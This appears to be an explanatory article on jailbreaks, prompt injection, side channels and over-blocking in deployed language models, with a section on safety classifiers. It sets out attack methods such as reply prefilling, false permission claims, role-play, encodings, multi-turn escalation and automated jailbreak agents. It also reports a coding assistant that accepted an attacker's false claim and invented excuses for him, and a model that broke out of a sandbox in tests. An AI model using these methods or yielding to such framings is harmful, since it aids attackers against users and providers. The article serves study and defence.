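# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and over-blocking in deployed language models

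## Deployment constraints and the three ways around them

Jailbreaks, prompt injections and side channels are three ways to get a deployed language model to do or reveal something its operators meant to prevent. Over-blocking is the opposite failure, in which defenses against these attacks block harmless requests.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A model that also acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account, is called an agent. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and sell access to them, developers build products on them, and users type requests into those products. Both providers and developers limit what the model may say and do. Any such limit is a deployment constraint, whether it is in the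 model's training, the surrounding software or the terms of an account. Researchers often use "guardrail" for a somewhat narrower set of things. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, uses the word for policies, system messages, filters and classifiers that act while the model is running.

Many constraints lie outside the model, so the same model can be deployed with different sets of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has added safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A claim that a model refuses something therefore applies to a particular deployment of that model.

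### One request through a deployed system

*Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), gives the example of an email assistant that can search a mailbox, read messages and send them. Its user asks it to find the latest email with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to her partner.

Before the model receives that sentence, the developer's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a set of standing instructions that describe the job, list the tools and set out what the assistant must not do. A system prompt cannot inspect or block anything itself. It works only as far as the model follows it, which providers train their models to do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which the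 model should use to settle conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reviews a version that ranks the platform's own rules first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and then guidelines. Under that version, the model should by default ignore instructions in untrusted data, such as the body of an email. The model has to learn this ranking, because no separate software enforces it. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that system prompts can also leak, which makes them a poor place for secrets.

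Next, an input classifier may check the request. A safety classifier is a smaller model, or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that scores text for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude, several of which can run at once, each looking for one kind of violation. An input classifier scores the request, and perhaps the conversation so far, before there is an answer, so it has to judge by topic and wording. A student and a poisoner may ask about a pathogen in much the same words. When the classifier flags a request, the system can refuse outright, add cautionary instructions to the system prompt, or send the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June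 2026, flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

The model has far more context: the system prompt, the request, the earlier conversation and, once it starts searching, the emails themselves. With that context, it can in principle tell a nurse's question about doses from a threat. Training has also given it a tendency to decline certain requests, known as trained refusals. Providers can adjust how readily the model refuses for different users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can become more conservative for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and then declines a broader range of dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. But trained refusals are not guaranteed, and rewording a request may change the model's response.

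An output classifier checks what the model has written before the user gets it, so it can catch a harmful answer even when the request was disguised as innocent. But if it reads only the replies, it can't stop an assistant from sending an email, because the assistant reports the email after sending it. Developers therefore have to monitor an agent's actions as well. OpenAI monitors every request in which Astra uses tools outside the company, which it says takes significant computing power, though its main concern is that the model might exceed its authority on its own initiative.

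Tool permissions are ordinary code, and much cruder. A permission check allows or blocks an action based on the name of the tool and the details of the action. Clever wording has no effect on it, but it cannot distinguish a good reason for a permitted action from a bad one. The developer of the email assistant might let it search freely but require a click from the user before it sends a message to an unfamiliar address. When OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex access to the internet in June 2025, it left the access off by default (Willison, 2025). Its Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", in which the agent can act on websites without the user's credentials.

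The assistant may open attachments or run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. These limits, too, apply regardless of the text's content. A sandbox confines damage when every other layer has failed, unless it is breached as well, and it has flaws like any other software. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

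Account enforcement comes last and works on a longer timescale. It can catch abuse that is visible only across many interactions, such as four thousand fundraising emails under forty names, each unremarkable on its own. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of abuse across an account. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn suspected violators, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The provider may not know who is using the model through a developer's product, so Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that developers pass along scrambled user IDs and themselves suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. These measures take effect only after the abuse has occurred, and a determined person can open another account.

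### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the provider's rules. Suppose the owner of the mailbox asks for a message that poses as a bank and requests passwords. The model declines, but she reframes the request until it writes the message. The people harmed are those who receive it. The term "jailbreaking" came from users. Greshake, Endres and colleagues recount in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that, shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many users reported getting round its filtering this way, typically by inventing a scenario in which the restrictions did not apply.

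How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once it complies. In March 2024 Willison thought the most common risk was an embarrassing screenshot, and knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbroken model. That assessment is now out of date. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction. A user who gets past its refusals could therefore get help with such attacks.

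In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party attacks the user through the model. A stranger sends the user an email that tells her assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. When she asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest and, if the attack works, follows the stranger's instructions instead of hers. She has broken no rule and may never learn what happened. A filter for weapons or hate speech would not catch the message, since people forward sales figures every day. For this reason, Willison warns against detection products that vendors train on jailbreaks but sell as protection from prompt injection.

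In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, told to translate a text, would follow a command inside the text instead. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. Many programs built database commands by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a prewritten command in the language SQL, so a visitor who typed a piece of SQL could make the database run it. Language-model products paste a user's text into a developer's prompt in the same way.

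Databases can avoid this problem if the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, because the database then never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes, with no reliable mark of who wrote which. Training models to follow authority levels is an attempt to teach them the distinction. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though this would be an improvement rather than a solution. In October 2025 the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, still called the problem unsolved.

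Goodside's cases were direct prompt injection, in which the person typing overrides the developer's instructions. Within days, people were attacking a live product, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They soon got it to disclose its own instructions and threaten the president. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't use the product but leaves instructions where the model will come across them, such as in a web page, an email, a file or the result of a tool call. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and found that text on a web page could steer the model even when the person reading the page couldn't see it. They also noted that an assistant able to both read and send email could pass an injection on to other mailboxes, as a computer worm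 does.

Not everyone follows these definitions. Peng and colleagues list prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking. The 2025 list of risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, instead treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, according to a summary carried by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, held much the same view until an online discussion changed his mind. The terms are easy to confuse because many products put their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has performed both a direct injection and a jailbreak. For anyone designing a defence, asking whether the user is the attacker or the victim is more useful than deciding which term applies.

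A side channel lets information escape without breaking any rule on content. Suppose the email assistant may not send anything without the user's approval but may show pictures in its answers. To show a picture, the user's browser requests it from a server, and the address in that request can carry text. The output classifier allows the picture because it is inoffensive, and the permission check doesn't block it because no email is sent. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes Roman Samoilenko's discovery that images in ChatGPT's answers could leak chat data this way. That attack relied on an injected instruction, but side channels can exist without one. For example, an outsider who only observes the traffic can learn something from the timing of a model's responses.

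### Two kinds of error

Any constraint can fail in two ways. It can miss an attack, or it can block a harmless request or action, which is a false positive. False positives in any layer are called over-blocking, or over-refusal when the model itself declines. For example, a rule against sending email to unknown addresses stops an attacker from stealing the sales figures by email, but it also blocks the first email to a new customer. Willison mentions the fear of triggering a safety filter by asking how to kill all the Apache processes on a server, which is a routine task for anyone who runs a website.

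An assistant can avoid missing attacks by refusing everything, or avoid blocking legitimate users by having no constraints, so evaluators need to measure both errors. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is met. Evaluators also need a measure of harm to ordinary use, such as benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking it. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and found that defences could cut harmful output while making the models worse at harmless tasks. Some defences also turned a previously safe answer into a harmful one. A model may also have a low attack success rate because it wasn't capable enough to carry out the disguised requests, which can be mistaken for safety.

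The two errors harm different people, and to different degrees. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. A count of missed attacks also covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which adjust to a defence's responses. They got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority.

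False positives affect some legitimate users more than others. More than 95% of Claude Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback, according to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, nonetheless found the range of biology questions that went to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Both can be true because most people never ask an assistant about biology, so these false positives fall mainly on users such as biologists, who ask about it all day.

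For a given classifier, catching more attacks generally means blocking more harmless requests, and how many more depends on where the operator sets the threshold. A better model or classifier can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI says that in its tests, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

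## How jailbreak prompts defeat a model's trained refusals

Models learn from examples to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input on which this learned behavior fails. Most current models refuse a blunt request for help with an attack, but the same request may succeed if the attacker changes its form or the conversation around it.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

A chat model first learns to predict text (pretraining), and later to follow instructions and decline certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that jailbreaks exploit the poor fit between these kinds of training. The models they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3) are long out of date, but researchers still build on their two explanations.

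Wei and colleagues called one way that refusal training fails "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for refusing. An attacker can therefore write a request that the model can't refuse without breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to open its reply in an agreeable tone. Few texts agree eagerly and then decline, so the model went on to answer. The agreeable opening made the difference, because GPT-4 stopped complying when they replaced it with a plain greeting.

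Jailbreaks can also work because of mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining. Pretraining data includes ciphers, file formats and minor languages, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these two ideas with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). They added 317 more that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming, which are the kind of example that safety training had drawn on. The researchers doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because making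 a model larger does not remove a conflict between its objectives, and each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover.

Qi and colleagues later found, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), that standard safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows because each token depends on those before it. If the reply begins some other way, little stops the model from complying. This helps explain why getting a model to begin its reply agreeably was so effective.

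Some interfaces let developers write the opening of a model's reply, and anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. *Lukas Struppek*, a staff page of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, summarises a November 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. Kimi almost always declined direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. When the testers began each reply with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

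Developers can train a model's refusals to extend beyond the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with a standard method on three models, measuring how strongly the models suppressed successive tokens in 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The models also became better at resisting attacks in which the attacker had written the opening of their reply.

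A model can keep writing a harmful reply while its internal activity contains a usable sign that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took partly written replies, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal activity at that marker. A simple statistical test on this activity could tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and it became more reliable as the reply went on. The activity at the reply's latest word gave a much weaker signal. Representing harm and refusing seem to be partly separate, and a jailbreak can disable the refusal while the model still represents the harm.

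### False permission, roles and persuasion

Many harmful requests differ from legitimate ones only in who is asking. A security tester and a criminal hacker both want to know whether a server has a flaw, and a model can't check which one it is talking to. A false claim of permission exploits the competing objectives of helping users and refusing harmful requests, because helping would be right if the claim were true.

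Real attackers rely heavily on claims that their work is authorized. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online. The attackers had used coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time the attacker said the work was allowed, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encodings or tricks. Attackers often claimed to own the target, or described the job as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, one fraud operator stored a standing approval in the assistant's memory so it applied to every later session.

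In one of the Talos cases, an operator was building a system to send mail to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied that they were former users of his own site. The names of the data files pointed to other companies, which was reason to doubt him, but the model accepted the claim, wrote that the ethical question had gone away, and made up an innocent explanation for the file names.

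These logs can't show how often claims of permission work, because they come only from attackers who were careless enough to expose them, and people who gave up after a refusal may have left little to find. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. There is no easy remedy, because a model that distrusted every claim of permission would turn those people away. This is how refusal training can also produce over-refusal.

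In role-play, an older approach, the user gives the model a character or an imaginary operating mode to which the rules supposedly don't apply. Refusing would then mean both disobeying the instruction and breaking character. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included three popular role-play prompts in a comparison of 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions. On average, these prompts succeeded on 43% to 62% of questions. They succeeded on at most 2% with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, probably because those models had learned to recognise such well-known scripts.

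Not every developer closes even the known gaps. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report FAR.AI's test in May 2026 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It blocked every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers then tried three attacks that required no expertise in machine learning, and these succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain:

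| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success across domains | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode | 100% | about 15 minutes | user's message |
| Invented user with special authorisation | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | user's message, system prompt |
| Reply that begins with a fake safety check | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | user's message, system prompt, start of the reply |

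The public jailbreak is the most damaging result. Someone had shared it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The other two need access that developers have but ordinary chat app users generally lack. DeepSeek also can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Complete systems with more layers of defense can be much harder to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest of four systems and above $14,000 for the two strongest.

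Ordinary social pressure also has an effect, though a smaller one. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help in making six regulated substances, and matched each persuasive prompt with a neutral one of similar length and tone. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the model first grants an easier, related request, raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Liking, which relies on praise, raised it only from 19% to 26%.

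Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, since persuasion could show the largest effect there. The 35.3% is therefore not a general rate of compliance with requests about drugs, and persuasion might do much less for requests that a model refuses every time. They tentatively suggest that models learn patterns of deference and consistency from human text, and that later training rewards them for being agreeable. All three models reasoned before answering, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them, but persuasion still worked on average.

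### Encodings, rare languages and images

Encoded requests exploit mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which the larger models had learned to read in pretraining. Safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, so the models could follow such requests but had not learned to refuse them.

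Some attacks work better on more capable models. Chu and colleagues translated forbidden questions into Zulu, which is scarce in training data. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but only 4% to 21% of the time on five smaller open-weight models and 1% on Google's PaLM 2. The weaker models probably did not understand the questions well enough to answer them. All of these models are old, and a developer can add any particular language or encoding to its safety training, but there is no complete list of the ways to write a request.

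Attackers can also combine methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. Chu and colleagues' figures fit this for capable models. On GPT-4, Base64 alone succeeded on 49% of questions, and adding instructions for the reply's opening and style raised this to 74%. On Vicuna, a weak model, the combination did no better than Base64 alone.

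Attackers can also use images to jailbreak models that accept them. They can put part of a request in a picture, where the model may not apply refusals it learned from text, or make changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that alter the model's response. Images suit automated attacks because a program can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, whereas in text it can only swap one word for another. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of such attacks, traces image attacks to the same two causes as text attacks.

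### Long conversations and divided tasks

Some attackers start with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden one a little at a time. By the time they ask it, the conversation contains a series of helpful answers for the model to continue. The commitment result in the persuasion study is a two-step version of this. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) also points to a gap in training: red-teamers usually kept to a single topic, and safety training included few multi-turn dialogues. Single-prompt tests can therefore overstate a model's resistance. Bondarev (2026), in *Cisco Research Shows Frontier AI Models Failing Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, reports that Cisco spread harmful requests over several turns on 15 closed models from five companies, and in the worst case got past the safeguards 88% of the time.

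Attackers can also split a project into parts that are harmless by themselves and ask for them in separate sessions, so that no single request warrants a refusal. Talos found attackers doing this effectively across sessions and files. The Hephaestus toolkit used more than a dozen agents with separate roles, described their tasks in neutral words, and gave no agent the whole objective.

Better refusal training can do little to stop an attacker who splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests, because the model never receives the information that would justify refusing. If it refused those requests, it would also refuse everyone who makes them for ordinary work. Reviewing an account's requests together has a better chance of catching the pattern, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts or providers.

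Even within one conversation, the harm may become clear only after the model has helped. Another operator in the Talos logs said that he was testing the defences of his home network and asked for a tool to flood it with traffic, which the model built. As he kept asking for changes, he appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected more and more firmly, but he already had the basic tool.

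### Attacks that machines write

A program can also search for jailbreaks. In one common method, it adds a string of text to a harmful request, changes the string piece by piece, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This exploits how much a refusal depends on its first tokens. The resulting string is often gibberish, which makes it easy to detect. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, a well-known attack of this type succeeded on 57% of questions on average, but on only 9% once a filter rejected improbable-looking text.

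Other programs generate variations on a jailbreak that a person wrote. The most successful attack in the comparison worked this way, succeeding on an average of 87% of questions across the nine models and 100% on DeepSeek-V3. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, reduced that average to zero. Variations on one template are similar to each other and unlike ordinary requests, so a classifier can be trained to detect them. Two attacks in which a second model rewrites each request from scratch had lower success rates without defences, at 64% and 65%, but still succeeded on 16% and 19% of questions with all eight of the study's defences running at once. Ranking attacks by their success on undefended models is therefore a poor way to judge which ones matter in a deployed system.

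The attacking model can now also plan and hold the conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and general instructions on persuasion. Each then talked to nine target models for up to ten turns without human help. The researchers used 70 harmful requests, and three other models scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

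The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a top-scoring reply from at least one target under at least one attacker, not the chance that a typical attack succeeded. DeepSeek-V3, the most vulnerable target, gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests under at least one of the four attackers. GPT-4o did so for 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant, did so for 2.86%, or two requests. When the researchers put the 70 requests to the models directly, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet had almost the same average harm score, about 0.5 each.

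As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its tactics or lost track of its role. Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, as an attacker on some of the requests. Only four of the targets' 900 replies reached the top score. This suggests that the ability to plan matters, but a comparison with one non-reasoning model can't settle that. Peng and colleagues describe research in which small attackers with about a billion parameters, trained by trial and error, jailbroke much larger models.

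In the same study, the researchers tested a simple defence that helped. They added a fixed reminder to every message a target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten of the requests, only five of 900 replies (0.6%) reached the top score, compared with 2.31% to 7.89% of replies in the main experiment, depending on the topic. These figures count single replies, so they can't be compared with the 97.14%. The average of the highest scores is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 4.0 to 2.6. The researchers did not establish how much the reminder would hurt ordinary conversations.

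### What success rates hide

Attack success rates depend on what researchers count as a success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply, even if it was inaccurate. Some earlier studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only replies that gave detailed, usable guidance, and they declined to compare their rate with those of other studies because the definitions differ so much.

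Most studies now use a language model to score replies. Hagendorff and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that their three judges agreed only moderately when sorting replies into categories, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Human judges have limits too, because it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work.

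The choice of questions can also inflate a success rate, so the rate means little without a baseline of the same questions asked with no attack. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, asking the forbidden questions directly succeeded 42% of the time. Most of these successes came from topics that companies' policies forbid but models rarely refuse. Direct questions about concealing the use of AI succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 3% for direct questions about illegal activities. On Llama 3.1, the 17 attacks averaged 26%, lower than the 39% for asking directly, apparently because the attack text itself triggered refusals.

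An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. One attack in the comparison scored 68% by sampling 50 replies to each question and counting a success if any reply was harmful, while the other attacks got one reply for each prompt they tried. Both rules are reasonable, since a real attacker can try again, but the resulting percentages measure different things.

Even a reply that counts as a success may be useless. To measure this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, needed questions that a model would refuse but that had checkable answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound sinister, which set off the model's existing refusals. They defined the jailbreak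 tax as

(B − J) / B,

where B is the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right, and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbreak obtains. Refusals don't count towards J, so the tax measures damage to the answers and not how often the attack gets through.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved about 8%. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy dropped by up to 26%. The study found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax, and larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

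Jailbreaks did not consistently reduce accuracy more on harder problems. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 44.5% of the problems at the hardest level of a competition mathematics set. The rewriting attack removed more than 80% of that accuracy, a smaller loss than on the school problems.

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, but attackers can choose others. Nikolić and colleagues found that showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy only slightly, though in one of their tests that attack worked less than 20% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under FAR.AI's attacks, which succeeded almost every time. A prompt that simply claims permission doesn't disguise the task, so there is little reason to expect it to make the answer worse.

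The usefulness of a flawed answer also depends on who receives it. An expert can spot an error and ask again, while a novice may not notice it. Talos found a similar divide in its logs. Novices built working tools that they could not improve, while skilled attackers built highly effective ones. Some less skilled attackers still did damage. One operator, whom Talos judged a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated attack. According to Axios, he scanned 9,180 machines on the internet and took passwords, keys and source code from 54 systems.

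## Safety classifiers around the model

A jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals still has to get past any safety classifiers the provider runs around the model. Classifiers are easier to change than refusals because a provider can retrain one or make it stricter without changing the model that users talk to. The best-documented ones, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

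The main purpose of safety classifiers is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field and so have the same effect as removing the model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many different questions and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only on an occasional question would be of little use to them.

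### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic starts with a constitution, which here means a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. It blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them, or making them on a larger scale. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed categories essential for limiting over-blocking, because they give the classifier examples of harmless chemistry to contrast with dangerous chemistry. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a category and repeat the steps that follow.

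A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a version of its model that was not trained to refuse to write both requests in every category and replies to them. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. This is meant to cover the encodings and rare languages that can get past refusal training. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply harmless requests.

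Anthropic fine-tunes language models on these examples to act as classifiers. The 2025 design has two, an input classifier for the request and an output classifier for the reply. The output classifier runs while the main model is still producing the reply, because a check at the end would keep users waiting for text to appear. After each token, it uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

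The software can't take back text that the user has already seen, and one high estimate is enough to end a reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training the estimate at each token separately, then gradually shifted the training target to the highest estimate so far, which determines whether a reply is cut off.

The last step is to set the thresholds, which requires the operator to decide first how much over-blocking to accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point over the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot use.

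### The first generation, 2025

The well-known results for the first Constitutional Classifiers come from two different systems. Human attackers tested one of them, a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic recruited them through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No technique in their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got six answers with the full detail of an unguarded model, across all their reports.

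A long technical process can fail if an attacker lacks the details of even one step. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, though only as an illustration, to argue that the classifiers could make help with long processes much less likely to succeed. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker may already know some of them.

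The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. That it withstood 3,000 hours of attacks shows how well a classifier can do when its operator gives little weight to refusals of legitimate requests.

Anthropic then built a more practical system, training new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, with many more categories of harmless content and with rules on chemical weapons only. This version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons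 rules, false positives were about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, so the 0.38-point increase was partly due to the narrower rules.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them using a technique that Anthropic judged universal. The 339 participants worked for about 3,700 hours in total. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, advantages that a real attacker would lack. Several of the best attacks used ciphers or replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

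How well classifiers work also depends on the software that acts on their scores. One report to the earlier bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

### Harm that shows only in context

Code words work against a pair of separate filters because one scores only the request and the other only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this division in the 2025 design.

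A reconstruction attack scatters fragments of a harmful question through a long, otherwise innocent text, and the model puts the question together only as it answers. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply, for example with metaphors whose meaning depends on the request. These disguises reduced the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions by a third to more than half.

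Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request. It scores the request first, then updates the score as each batch of reply tokens arrives. The software stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation each time. The method needed no new training because an ordinary input classifier worked well when the researchers also gave it the reply.

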